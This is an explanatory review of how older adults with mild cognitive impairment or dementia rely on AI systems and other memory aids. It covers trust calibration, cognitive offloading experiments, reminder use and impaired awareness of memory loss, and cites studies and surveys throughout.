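# Relying on AI systems to support a failing memory: recall, error detection and how to signal doubt

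## What does well-calibrated reliance mean when memory is failing?

A memory aid is anything outside the head that someone uses to remember, such as a shopping list, a wall calendar or a pill box with a compartment for each day. Psychologists call the records among these aids external stores. In the past few years, people have also begun to use AI systems as memory aids. Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer typed or spoken questions, voice assistants in smart speakers read out reminders, and some phone apps record and summarise conversations. Unlike a calendar, which contains the words its owner wrote in it, a chatbot composes a new answer to each question, and that answer can be wrong even when it is fluent and polite.

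People whose memory is failing stand to gain a great deal from an AI system's help with recall, but they are badly placed to check it. Consider a 78-year-old woman with mild cognitive impairment (MCI), a measurable decline in memory or thinking that does not yet take away everyday independence. On Monday, a nurse at her clinic explained a new medicine. On Wednesday, she asks the assistant on her phone, which kept notes of the visit, whether the clinic said one tablet or two. The assistant answers "two". She has to decide whether to take two tablets, with no memory of the nurse's words to check the answer against.

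### What fails, and when

Her trouble is with episodic memory, the memory for particular events in one's own life. Semantic memory holds general knowledge, such as the fact that penicillin is an antibiotic. Prospective memory is remembering to do something later, such as taking the tablet at eight.

These kinds of memory decline at different rates. In normal ageing, people learn new names and events more slowly and recall them with more effort, while their vocabulary and general knowledge hold up well. Older people tend to do worse than younger people on laboratory tests of prospective memory, but often do as well or better with errands in their own lives, where they can use calendars and habits. When MCI mainly affects memory, people forget recent conversations and appointments and may ask the same question twice, but they still know what a tablet is for. Some stay at that level for years,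 some improve, and some develop dementia, a decline severe enough to take away everyday independence. Alzheimer's disease, the most common cause of dementia, usually affects memory of recent events first, and word meanings and general knowledge later. Vascular dementia, which follows damage to the brain's blood supply, often shows first as slowed thinking and poor planning.

Metamemory, a person's judgement of how good their own memory is, can weaken as well. Someone may then forget a conversation without realising it.

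### Reliance, too much and too little

Engineers were studying when to depend on machines long before chatbots existed. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people work with automated equipment, separates trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a machine or a person will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an aid's answer or leaving a task to it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. The woman with the tablets may tell a survey that she does not trust AI and still take two on its advice.

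Calibrated reliance avoids both over-reliance, which means relying on an aid when it is likely to be wrong, and under-reliance, which means refusing an aid that is likely to be right. Lee and See's example of over-reliance is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Some paper-mill operators showed under-reliance when they rejected automated controllers.

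Well-calibrated reliance requires telling right answers from wrong ones, which a general level of caution does not do. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers and 90 are right. A user who accepts nine answers in ten, choosing at random, has matched her acceptance to its accuracy, yet on average she accepts nine of the ten wrong answers and rejects nine right ones. Lee and See call part of this skill functional specificity, which means trusting a system for some functions and not for others. *Applied AgeTech in Real Life* (2026), a small study by AARP, the American organisation for older people, describes a man in its over-80 group who shows a rough form of it. Charles will not take health guidance from AI because he cannot risk its being wrong, but he asked an AI system what to ask firms bidding to install a heat pump, and then had it compare the bids. He decides by how serious a mistake would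 be, which is sensible, though it may lead him to turn down sound health information.

Writers on AI also use "calibrated" to describe the model alone. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given at 80% are right 80% of the time. This definition leaves out the user, who may ignore the figure, misread it or forget it. A calibrated model can also be uninformative. An assistant that attached "80% sure" to every answer and was right four times in five would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures would not help the user decide which answers to doubt. A user can still judge when to trust an assistant that states no confidence at all, if she has learned that it is dependable on opening hours and poor on doses.

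### What a failing memory changes

Even a patchy recollection is a useful check. Suppose the assistant gets the dose right nine times in ten, the woman's own recollection is right eight times in ten, and the two make their mistakes independently. If both come up with "two", the chance that two is correct is

(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), or about 97%.

If she seems to remember "one", the chance that the assistant is right drops to

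(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or about 69%,

and she would do well to ring the clinic. Now let her recollection decline to a coin toss. Both sums come to 90%, whatever she seems to remember. The assistant has not got any worse, but she has lost her alarm.

The same decline gives her more reason to depend on the assistant, because her guesses are now wrong half the time and the assistant only one time in ten. So advice to "trust AI less" as memory fails can be bad advice. She needs a third option besides accepting the assistant's answer and guessing, such as ringing the clinic. Ringing is worth the bother when the bother is smaller than the harm of a wrong dose multiplied by the chance that the assistant is wrong. That is easily true for a blood thinner but may not be for a vitamin pill. MCI can also make the call harder, since she has to find the number, hold the question in mind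 and remember the reply.

This is partial verification: she can check some answers, or check them unreliably, but not all.

Memory loss can make it harder to learn from experience how much to trust an AI system. *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, an article by Yarza Navarro-Schär from the MIT AgeLab, a research group on ageing, explains that users calibrate their trust when using a system gives them enough information to correct their expectations. A person who has forgotten last week's wrong answer cannot learn from it unless somebody wrote it down. The article leaves open whether older users need different help with calibration from younger ones. People with impaired memory seem the most likely to need it, though this is an inference, not a finding.

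### Three kinds of aid, by how the user can check them

Reminders stand in for prospective memory. The user can often check a reminder against something in the room, such as the pharmacist's label or the compartments of a pill box. A reminder that never sounds is harder to catch because the user has nothing to check.

Other aids stand in for episodic memory by answering questions about the user's own past, such as what the nurse told her, whether she has already paid the plumber, or what her daughter said over breakfast. Sometimes a letter, a bank statement or another person can show whether the answer is right, but often nothing can. If the assistant's note of a remark made in her kitchen is wrong, there may be no other record to check it against.

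General questions, such as whether a medicine can be taken with grapefruit juice, are the easiest to check in principle, because leaflets, websites and pharmacists can answer them. But looking things up also takes memory. *Exploring Information Access in Aging Populations and Those With Dementia* (2026), from the University of Strathclyde, asked older people in the UK to rate statements about web search from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On being able to remember what they were searching for during a search, healthy respondents averaged 4.8 and those with MCI or dementia averaged 4.0. On feeling lost during a search, the averages were 1.5 and 2.4. These are self-ratings, and poor metamemory could make them too high or too low, but the gap is large.

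The woman's question about her tablets involves more than one kind of information. What the nurse said on Monday is an event, perhaps recorded only in the assistant's note. The medicine's usual dose is a general fact. The dose printed on the box is a third kind, and probably the most useful to her, because the pharmacist's label should carry the prescriber's instruction for her in particular. If the assistant sent her to the box, she would not have to judge its notes.

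### Whether to ask, and whether to accept

Anyone who uses an external store makes two decisions, which the philosopher Santiago Arango-Muñoz calls the selection problem and the endorsement problem in *Scaffolded Memory and Metacognitive Feelings* (2013). The selection problem is whether to look for an answer in one's own memory or outside it. The endorsement problem is whether to accept the answer that comes back. The woman with the tablets faces the selection problem when she chooses between trying to recall the nurse's words, asking the phone and asking her husband (couples often divide up what they remember, which psychologists call transactive memory). She faces the endorsement problem when she reads "two" and decides whether to trust it before taking the tablets.

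In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who carries a notebook everywhere and writes down whatever he learns. When he hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address, finds that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Another character, Inga, simply remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so the entry counts as one of his beliefs. They point to four features of the case: Otto seldom acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get at its contents, he automatically endorses whatever he finds there, and each entry is there because he consciously accepted it earlier.

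Clark and Chalmers also describe Twin Otto, who once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake and so walks to 51st Street. They use him to argue that beliefs need not be in the head, but his case also shows how someone who relies on a memory aid can act on an error in it. Experimenters have since planted false entries in healthy volunteers' lists to see whether the volunteers notice. If the notebook is nearly always right and Otto can't check it against his own memory, accepting every entry will serve him better than guessing, but he will never catch a mistake that way.

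Michaelian (2012) argues in *Is external memory memory?*, a reply to Clark and Chalmers, that human memory works differently from Otto's use of his notebook. People do not automatically believe what their memory offers. They judge where a recollection probably came from and how easily it came to mind, and they reject some of what they retrieve. On this account, Otto also decides whether to accept an entry, but he always accepts it.

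An AI assistant is less like Otto's notebook than it seems. Otto wrote the entries himself, but the woman never read or approved the assistant's note of her appointment. Clark and Chalmers's fourth feature is therefore missing, and she lacks the best reason to accept the note without question. Arango-Muñoz agrees with one of the journal's editors that Otto would face both problems as soon as he used something other than the notebook, such as a phone.

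In Arango-Muñoz's account, people solve the two problems using metamemory, which produces a feeling of confidence or doubt that guides their choice. This is plausible for healthy adults. When metamemory is impaired, however, the feeling may be absent or misleading, and the doubt would have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from the assistant.

An 82-year-old man with MCI in the Strathclyde focus groups had quizzed a chatbot about history he had taken part in, and its account differed from his. When he objected, it apologised at once, which confused him. Had he not been there, he said, "I would have believed everything the machine told me". He was one of ten people in those groups, and nobody measured what he would have believed. Still, his example shows the difficulty, because his only way to check the chatbot was to remember the events himself.

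### How many older people use these systems

The Strathclyde researchers also ran an online survey, which received 286 valid responses, 194 from healthy older people and 92 from or on behalf of people with MCI or early dementia. Web search was used by 98% and generative AI by 14%, with almost no difference in generative AI use between people with impairment (14.1%) and those without (13.9%). The sample does not represent older people in Britain as a whole, because respondents volunteered through social media, flyers and a dementia research register, and anyone who was not online was unlikely to take part. The survey also defined generative AI as text chatbots, so it left out voice assistants.

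American figures are higher and rising. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 23% of people aged 65 and over use chatbots, up from 12% in 2024, when the question was worded slightly differently. In this age group, 7% use chatbots daily, 11% have used them for medical advice and 24% own a smart speaker. Pew's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) found that ChatGPT use among people aged 65 and over rose from 4% in 2023 to 19% in 2026. Pew does not break its results down by memory impairment.

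Counting only chatbot users misses some exposure to AI-written text. In the same Pew survey, 38% of over-65s read the AI-written summaries that search engines now place above their results, and another 14% were not sure whether they did. Some web searchers in the UK survey who said they did not use generative AI may well have been reading its output.

Among the UK respondents who did not use generative AI, 69% would consider using it, though several set conditions. One person with MCI or dementia wanted to be "absolutely assured" that the answers were true and to be able to compare them with sources they already trusted.

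## Does storing information outside the head weaken unaided recall?

A person can check an assistant's answer against her own memory, but relying on the assistant may weaken that memory. Someone who knows her phone is taking notes at the clinic has less reason to listen closely to the nurse. This is an example of cognitive offloading, the psychological term for using something outside the head, such as a note or a reminder, to reduce mental work.

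Psychologists have mostly used one kind of experiment to study how storing information outside the head affects memory. People study some material, usually a list of words, and type it or write it down as they go. They expect to have their list during the memory test, but the experimenter takes it away. A comparison group makes the same list but knows beforehand that it will not be available. Everyone then writes down as many words as they can remember, a test called free recall. Because both groups recorded the same material, a difference in their scores should reflect whether they expected to have the list.

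### The "Google effect" and its replications

The best-known early work is *Google effects on memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011), which reports four studies. In one, people typed trivia statements into a computer, and those who believed it had erased the statements recalled more of them than those who believed it had saved them. The researchers also concluded that people who expect to have access to information later remember less of the information itself and more about where to find it. Others named this the Google effect, although The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, pointed out that the research did not involve the internet and that notebooks or friends might have produced the same result.

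A well-publicised attempt to repeat this work failed, but it tested a different claim. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated one experiment from each of 21 papers, taking the first with a statistically significant result where a paper contained several. From the paper by Sparrow and her co-authors, they repeated a colour-naming task meant to show that hard trivia questions make people think of computers. Participants held a six-digit number in mind while pressing keys to name the colours of printed words. If the questions had made them think of computers, computer-related words were expected to distract them and slow them down. The effect did not appear.

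The replication team had to program the task from the published description because the original researchers did not answer requests for materials. The researchers later pointed out differences between the two versions. For example, their participants memorised a new number for each word, while those in the replication kept the same number throughout. Camerer and colleagues thought it implausible that this mattered but could not rule it out. According to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018), eight of the 21 studies failed to replicate, and the replication effects averaged about half the original size. That is a good reason to be wary of the 2011 paper as a whole, but the team never repeated the experiment with saved and erased statements.

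Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, repeated the experiment and found that participants remembered erased statements better than saved ones only if they had first had a practice phase in which saving worked reliably. Participants whose practice phase had unreliable saving did not show the effect. In their second experiment, with reliable saving, the effect appeared again and held across ten topics of trivia. People seem to need some experience of a store working before saving information there weakens their own memory of it.

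Later experiments give participants that experience by letting them use their lists for the first few tests. Kelly, Karimjee and colleagues (2025) report in *Does expecting external memory support cost recognition memory?* that the loss is then 0.8 standard deviations or more in many free-recall experiments, a large effect by psychologists' usual standard.

### Less effort while studying

One explanation is that people skip the work of memorising when they expect to read the answers off a list. Kelly and Risko (2022), in *Study effort and the memory cost of external store availability*, tested this with 90 adults online (mean age about 36) and then repeated the experiment with 110 more (mean age about 39). Each person studied four lists of 20 words, typing each word and moving on when ready. For the first three tests, the typed list stayed on the screen, and participants scored close to 100%.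 On the fourth test, nobody had the list, and only half of the participants had learned this before they started studying.

In the first experiment, people who expected to have the list recalled 24% of its words (about five), while those who were warned recalled 47% (about nine). In the second, the figures were 26% and 43%.

The people who were warned also worked harder. In the first experiment, they spent about three quarters of a second longer on each word than on the previous list, while the others did not slow down. About 82% of them reported using a memory strategy, such as making up a sentence to link several words or sorting the words into groups, compared with 40% of those who expected to have the list. In the second experiment, the shares were 55% and 27%.

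Effort explains only part of the gap in recall. In Kelly and Risko's statistical analysis, strategy use accounted for 45% of the gap in the first experiment and 37% in the second. Extra study time accounted for 21% and 27%, and the shares for the two factors probably overlap. Some of the remainder may be effort the researchers failed to measure. Participants described their strategies after the test, when they already knew how well they had done, and they had to type every word whether or not they were trying to learn it.

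Kelly and Risko also suggest that the surprise of losing the list could itself disrupt recall. The cause of forgetting matters for memory aids because it affects whether the information can be recovered. A woman who never took in the nurse's instruction cannot get it back, but if she is flustered because her phone is dead, she may well remember it an hour later, or when her husband prompts her.

Other experiments give mixed support for the effort account. Offloading impairs memory more for words at the start of a list, which people usually rehearse most, than for words at the end, and it hardly affects memory for words that stand out from the rest. Both findings fit the account. But Kelly and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants who expected to get only the beginnings of the items they had studied seemed to study as hard as people who expected no help, yet still remembered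 less when the help did not come.

### Keeping a copy or relying on the store

Researchers call it duplicative offloading when people write something down and also memorise it, and substitutive offloading when they keep it only in an external store. Dupre and Ball (2026), in *Let it go*, compare the first to backing up a file online while keeping a copy on the computer, and the second to moving the file online to free up space.

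Researchers had some reason to doubt that people would use reminders as a substitute for remembering. Older theories of prospective memory hold that an unfinished intention stays active in the mind until the person carries it out. An earlier experiment from the same laboratory seemed to support this, because students with a perfectly reliable reminder thought about their task as often as students without one. But those students had used the reminders only once and may not yet have learned to depend on them.

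Dupre and Ball ran two sessions with 320 undergraduates at the University of Texas at Arlington. In each session, the students memorised four word pairs, such as DUNE and MANOR. They then judged whether each of a series of letter strings on a screen was a real word. If DUNE came up, they were to press the space bar and type MANOR. The target words appeared only in the second part of the session. During the first part, the computer stopped the students four times to ask whether they were thinking about the letter task, the word pairs or something else.

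In the first session, the researchers promised two of the three groups reminders and displayed the word pairs at the top of their screens. They told the third group nothing about reminders. Before the second session, they told one reminder group that reminders were certain to appear and the other that the chance was 50%. Regardless of what they had been told, some students in each group then had reminders for all the targets and the rest had none.

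| What students expected in the second session | Correct responses when reminders appeared | Correct responses when they did not | Share of answers reporting thoughts about the word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain reminders | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.13–0.16 |
| A 50% chance of reminders | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.30–0.32 |
| No mention of reminders | none given | 0.24–0.29 | 0.36–0.45 |

Students who were promised reminders and received them responded correctly to about three of the four targets (a proportion of 0.76). Those who were promised reminders but did not receive them averaged fewer than one, and students who were never told about reminders averaged about one.

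Students' reports of what they were thinking about help to explain this. In the first session, the groups thought about the word pairs about equally often. By the second, students who were certain of their reminders thought about the pairs much less than students without reminders did, and more about the letter task. Trusting the reminders let them stop rehearsing, which did no harm as long as the pairs appeared on the screen. When the pairs did not appear, these students had little memory of their own to rely on. Certainty did not make the reminders more effective, since students who expected them only half the time did just as well when they appeared.

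The evidence for the loss is weaker than the evidence for the shift in thoughts. The difference between 0.15 and 0.29 was statistically significant, but its Bayes factor, a measure of how much better the data fit a difference than no difference, was 2.78. Dupre and Ball treat anything between 1 and 3 as inconclusive. The Bayes factor for the difference in thoughts between the certain group and the group without reminders was above 1,000. There was also no reliable difference between the students who felt certain (0.15) and those who expected reminders half the time (0.21). The researchers ran the conditions with and without reminders as separate experiments, one after the other, and then analysed them together. Surprise could explain part of the drop here too.

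### What people gain by offloading

The withheld-list experiments measure what happens when an aid fails, but the aids people use usually work. Richmond (2024) reports that studies have consistently found that people do better when they can offload than when they rely on memory alone. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, a paper on teaching people when to set reminders, cites laboratory tasks in which offloading cut memory errors by 90% or more, and studies of everyday life that found strong improvements.

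Silva, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *Between Alarms and Scheduling*, used a longer delay and a more natural task. They asked 152 students in Portugal, with a mean age of 22, to send an email at 7 p.m. two days later. One group set a reminder, another scheduled the email in advance, and a third relied on memory. Both offloading groups did better than the memory group. This is expected for the scheduled emails, since the computer sent them, but the students with reminders still had to send the email themselves.

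Offloading information can also improve memory for other information. Storm and Stone (2015) had students study one file of words, either save it or close it without saving, and then study a second file. The students remembered more of the second file when they had saved the first, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*. Saving probably helps because trying to remember the first words interferes with learning new ones, and students can stop trying once the words are saved. In support of this explanation, the benefit disappeared when students thought the saved file might not be there later. Scientific American reports that it also disappeared when the first file held two words instead of eight, presumably because two words were too few to interfere.

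*Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory* (2021) repeated the finding in three experiments and extended it from words to movements. In the third experiment, participants had poorer memory for the words they had saved, so the benefit can occur alongside weaker memory for saved material. The benefit does not always appear. Silva and colleagues also showed their students a three-minute news report and expected those who had scheduled the email to remember the report best, since they had nothing left to keep in mind, but two days later the three groups recalled about the same amount. One email may have been too small a burden for offloading it to make a difference.

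### Which memories suffer

People normally remember important things better than trivial ones, partly because they try harder to remember them. In *The effect of external store reliance on actual and predicted value-directed remembering*, Park, Kelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether this still holds when people store the information outside their heads. Participants studied lists of 24 words, half worth 12 points each if recalled and half worth 3. They could use their typed lists on the first three tests but not on the last two, once with a warning and once without.

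With a warning, students in the first experiment recalled 11 percentage points more of the high-value words than of the low-value ones. Without a warning, they recalled 2 points fewer of the high-value words. In a second experiment with students, the advantage for high-value words was 14 points with a warning and 4 without. A third experiment found a similar pattern in 90 adults with a mean age of about 35. A person who trusts her notes may therefore remember the dose of a blood thinner no better than the colour of the clinic's chairs. This comparison is loose, because a few points in a word game are a weak incentive. Park and colleagues expect people to make more effort to remember something as important as a wedding anniversary, or when they doubt the external store.

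In the third experiment, people also predicted how many words they would recall, after learning that the list was gone. They slightly underestimated their recall after studying with a warning, but overestimated it by 16 percentage points after studying in the belief that they would have the list. In the second case, their predictions were also less closely related to how well each person did. They realised that they would remember less than usual, but not how much less. This is a problem for someone deciding whether to check an assistant's answer against her own memory, because her memory is weaker and she trusts it too much.

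Researchers disagree about whether people keep the gist of what they store. Lu, Kelly and Risko (2020), in *Offloading information to an external store increases false recall*, used word lists built around a single theme. A list containing "bed", "rest" and "dream" tends to make people recall "sleep" although it was never there. People who expected to have their list at the test remembered fewer of its words but produced the missing theme word at least as often as those who did not. They had kept the theme but lost details, which can make people confident about something that never happened.

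Magen and Tomer-Offen (2025), in *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, found that people who rely on a stored list can also forget its theme. Relational processing means noticing what items have in common, such as that apples and pears are both fruit, while item-specific processing means noticing what sets each one apart. In two experiments, 40 students each typed out 48 words in random order, six from each of eight categories. Those who wrongly expected to have the list during recall remembered words from fewer categories, remembered fewer words from each category, and were less likely to recall members of a category together.

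Magen and Tomer-Offen think the theme was easy to notice in Lu and colleagues' short lists, whereas a long, mixed list takes effort to organise. Everyday records are probably more like the mixed list. Someone who has put a month of appointments into her phone may forget which days are busy as well as the times of particular visits. This makes Sparrow and colleagues' proposal that people reliably remember where to find what they have stored less certain, although Magen and Tomer-Offen tested memory for categories, not locations.

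In most of these experiments, people have to recall words without prompts, but checking an assistant is usually easier. The woman with the tablets hears "two" and has to judge whether it matches what the nurse said. This is closer to a recognition test, in which people see an item and say whether they have seen it before. In Kelly and colleagues' five experiments, offloading impaired recognition slightly. It mainly affected recollection, the sense of remembering the moment of studying a word, rather than a vague feeling that the word is familiar. Participants did not expect any impairment.

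Magen and Tomer-Offen found a bigger loss. In their first experiment, students who had expected to have the list recognised 68% of its words, compared with 85% for students who had not, and wrongly accepted 20% of new words, compared with 11%. The second experiment gave almost the same figures. Their test was probably harder because the new words came from the same categories as the old ones, so remembering that the list contained fruit would not help a student reject "plum". An assistant's wrong answer is likely to resemble the right one in the same way, with one tablet instead of two or Thursday instead of Tuesday. Experiments with altered lists have tested whether people catch such errors when the store itself contains them.

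### When the trade is worth making

Offloading improves performance when the store is available, but lowers unaided recall when people have learned to trust the store and it then fails. We can use Dupre and Ball's figures to estimate how often it would have to fail before a person would be better off without it. If reminders come with probability *p*, students who trust them completely will on average score 0.76*p* + 0.15(1 − *p*). Students without reminders scored at most 0.29. The two scores are equal when *p* is about 0.23, so on these figures reminders that came only one time in four would still be better than none. This estimate is rough because it treats every missed task as equally serious and assumes that people would keep trusting reminders that failed three times in four, which nobody would. It also assumes that a reminder is either right or absent, whereas an AI assistant can give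 a wrong one.

Partly doubting an aid may be best for someone who wants both the aid and a memory to check it with. When reminders came, students who had expected them half the time did as well as students who had been certain of them. The doubtful students also kept thinking about the word pairs in the meantime, which left less attention for the other task. This approach is hard to recommend to a person with a poor memory, for whom rehearsal takes effort and may not work.

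How people learn material also affects how much they need to look it up later. In *The effect of learning strategies on offloading decisions in response recall*, Donet, Marshall and Serra (2025) had students learn foreign words either by repetition or by inventing a link between each word and its translation. Students who invented links later looked at the on-screen answer less often. An assistant could ask its user to restate an instruction in her own words before saving it, though the experiment does not show that this would help someone with memory impairment.

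Almost everyone in these experiments was young or middle-aged. The samples were mostly undergraduates, and the online samples had mean ages in the thirties. Silva and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a neurological condition. The lists were also short, and most delays lasted seconds or minutes, whereas a person might be asked about a clinic visit days later.

These results may not carry over to people whose memory is failing, who could be harmed either less or more by offloading. Kelly and Risko's participants recalled five words instead of nine when they relied on the list, but a person who could learn only two words without it has at most two to lose. She also has more to gain while the list is available, which suggests that people with poorer memory should benefit most from offloading, though Richmond describes the evidence for this as mixed. However, the little she still remembers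 may be her only check on what the assistant tells her, so losing it could matter more to her than losing four words mattered to the participants.

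## Do older people use memory aids as much as they need to?

People with a poor memory have the most to gain from reminders, but they first have to decide to use them. Counting reminders does not show whether someone uses enough, because the right number depends on how much they would forget without reminders and how much trouble reminders are to set. *Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses* defines optimal use as relying on aids as often as necessary but no more. To measure this, a researcher has to know how well each person would do with the aid and without it.

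### Putting a price on reminders

The psychologist Sam Gilbert and colleagues at University College London devised a task for this purpose, and *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reviews the research that uses it. In the latest version, a participant sees six numbered circles in a box and drags them to the bottom edge in order. A new circle replaces each one that leaves. Some new circles appear in blue, orange or pink for two seconds before turning yellow. When it is time to move one of these circles, the participant must drag it to the edge that matches its original colour instead. She can hold the instruction in mind until then, or she can move the circle next to that edge at once, so that its position reminds her, as a parcel left by the front door would.

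The participant then has to choose between the two methods. She can earn 10 points for each coloured circle she gets right from memory, or a smaller number, which changes from trial to trial, for each one she gets right with reminders. On some trials the computer chooses the method for her, which shows how accurate she is with each. From those two figures the researchers calculate the value at which she should not mind which method she uses:

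indifference point = 10 × (accuracy from memory ÷ accuracy with reminders)

Suppose she gets 60% right from memory and 100% with reminders. Her memory earns her 6 points per circle on average, so her optimal indifference point is 6. She should use reminders when they earn more than that and rely on her memory when they earn less. The researchers use her choices to find the value at which she actually switches, then subtract it from the optimal point to get her reminder bias. If she switches at 4, her bias is +2, and she sometimes uses reminders when her memory would earn her more. If she switches at 8, her bias is −2, and she sometimes relies on her memory when reminders would earn her more.

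A positive bias in this game may be reasonable in daily life, where a phone alarm takes seconds to set and a missed blood thinner can do serious harm. Performance on the task is somewhat related to everyday remembering. In an earlier version, where using reminders did not reduce the points earned, Gilbert offered participants small bonuses for visiting a web page two, five and seven days later. Those who did better with the circles collected slightly more bonuses.

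### Why younger adults use too many reminders

Studies in which people earn fewer points for answers given with reminders have consistently found a bias towards reminders, mostly in samples of young and middle-aged adults. The untrained group in the first experiment of *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* is typical. They got 65% of the circles right from memory and 97% with reminders, though they had predicted they would get only 47% right from memory. To maximise their score, they should on average have switched to reminders when these earned 6.7 points per circle, but they switched at 5.1, a bias of 1.6 points.

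Low confidence explains part of this bias. Gilbert and colleagues report that less confident people set more reminders than equally able people with more confidence. In one experiment, confidence predicted reminder-setting even though it was unrelated to how good participants' memories were. Confidence cannot be the whole explanation, though, because people made overconfident by easy practice and encouraging feedback set fewer reminders but still too many. People also seem to want to avoid the effort of remembering, since paying them for their scores reduced the bias without removing it.

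### Older adults need more reminders but do not prefer them

Older people often manage everyday errands well despite their poorer laboratory scores, and one suggested explanation is that they use reminders more. Gilbert's *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment* (2015) could hardly test this, because only 18 of its 1,196 participants were 60 or over. Some studies had also found that older adults had little confidence in their memories, so Gilbert and colleagues expected them to favour reminders, but two later experiments did not support this.

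In the first, Scarampi and Gilbert (2021) gave the unpriced task to adults aged 18 to 30 and 65 to 84. Each trial had one or three special circles. Without reminders, the older group did worse, mainly when there were three. When everyone was free to set reminders, the older adults set slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they still did worse than the younger adults. They also overestimated how well they would do from memory, whereas the younger adults' predictions were accurate.

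In *Optimal Cognitive Offloading*, Tsai (2023) tested 88 younger and older adults on a task in which using reminders reduced the reward for each item remembered. The older adults remembered less unaided and used more reminders, but only the younger adults used them more often than was optimal. The younger adults overestimated how much reminders would help, and the older adults underestimated it.

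Someone can use more reminders than another person and still favour them less, as a made-up example shows. A 25-year-old remembers 70% of the circles unaided, so with perfect reminders her indifference point should be 7, but she takes reminders whenever they are worth at least 5 points. A 75-year-old remembers 30%, so his should be 3, but he takes them only when they are worth at least 4. If the offers run from 2 to 9 points, he takes reminders on six of the eight and she takes them on five. He uses more because he remembers less, but relative to their own memories, he uses too few and she uses too many.

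It is less clear whether older people as a group use too few memory aids. Gilbert and colleagues, summarising Tsai's experiment, report that the older group had no significant bias in either direction, which suggests that their choices were about right on average. Older adults are not always overconfident, either. Scarampi and Kliegel (*Metacognition for prospective memory performance in younger and older adults*) found that both age groups were underconfident when they estimated their own scores and overconfident when they compared themselves with other people their age. Older adults who felt older were more overconfident.

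Points may also be a poor measure of what older people want to remember. Murphy and Castel (2023) found that younger adults tended to offload information that was worth the most in the experiment, while older adults tended to offload information that was important in itself. Someone who cares more about her medicines than her score could look inefficient in the circles task and still manage her own reminders well.

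### When nobody has to set the reminder

Ball, Peper and Robison (2024), in *Reminders Eliminate Age-Related Declines in Prospective Memory*, displayed reminders at the top of a screen while participants judged how many syllables each word had. Participants also had to press the space bar whenever they saw a target. An eye tracker recorded how often they looked up at the reminders.

In the first experiment, 57 students and 39 adults aged 55 to 77 watched for either one or four particular words. The age groups did equally well with and without reminders. The second experiment, with 44 younger adults (mean age 21) and 37 older ones (mean age 68), used categories, so a participant watching for fruit had to react to "peach". Without reminders, older adults missed more targets than younger adults when watching for four categories, and age accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores. With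 reminders, the difference disappeared. The older adults had been overconfident about doing without reminders, but when they had reminders for four categories, they looked at them more often than the younger adults did.

This is encouraging because it suggests that older people can correct a wrong estimate of their memory during a task, but the statistical evidence is fairly weak. Reminders helped the older group more overall, but the test of whether this depended on the number of categories did not reach significance. The researchers still compared the age groups in each condition because they had predicted where a gap would appear.

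*When Reminders Fail to Eliminate Age Differences in Prospective Memory* describes a similar experiment with the opposite result. Participants had reminders for none of the targets, for all of them, or for those they chose. Reminders helped both age groups, but the gap between them did not shrink, even when every target had a reminder. The older adults were overconfident and neither set nor checked reminders more often than the younger adults. Ball and colleagues describe an earlier study in which older and younger adults checked a to-do list equally often in a board game imitating daily life, and the age gap persisted. In these three studies, the gap closed only where the older adults looked at their reminders more. None of the studies assigned people to look more often, so the extra checking may not have closed the gap, but the pattern is a reason to prefer an alarm that sounds to a list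 that someone has to consult.

Older people who know their memory is poor may still not use memory aids as much as they need to. According to *Awareness of Performance on a Functional Cognitive Performance-Based Assessment*, far fewer older adults than younger adults choose effective strategies, and older adults often do not change their approach after noticing their mistakes. Gilbert and colleagues report something similar in children under nine, who knew that three things were harder to remember than one but did not set more reminders for three.

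### When people do not know that their memory is failing

These experiments compared younger adults with older volunteers, not with patients. In MCI and dementia, a person's judgement of their own memory may also be impaired. Neurologists call unawareness of one's own deficit anosognosia. For example, some people with Alzheimer's disease forget appointments but believe that their memory is fine. Anosognosia tends to become more common as the disease advances, though some people lose awareness early and others keep much of it for years.

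Clinicians usually assess patients' awareness of their memory problems by asking the patient and a relative the same questions about the patient's memory and comparing the answers. Researchers may instead ask people to predict their score on a memory test. The methods do not always agree, partly because an exhausted relative can exaggerate the problems, so estimates of how many patients lack awareness vary widely. Awareness varies especially in MCI, where some people overrate their memory, some judge it well, and some, particularly those who are anxious or depressed, underrate it. Clinics probably see more of the people who have noticed a change, since that is a common reason to go.

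People with Alzheimer's disease often overestimate how well they will do on a memory test, then lower their estimate after taking it. They can notice that they are forgetting, but the correction may not last. One explanation is that they forget the evidence of their decline and keep judging themselves by the memory they had before the illness. Damage to the parts of the brain that monitor performance may also stop some people from noticing their errors at all.

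Under the indifference formula, a man who would remember 20% of the circles unaided should use perfect reminders whenever they are worth more than 2 points a circle. If he believes he would remember 60%, he will refuse them until they are worth more than 6. When they are worth 5, he relies on his memory, expecting to average 6 points a circle, and averages 2. At home, the same overconfidence would lead him not to set an alarm for his tablets or not to ask the assistant whether he has taken them.

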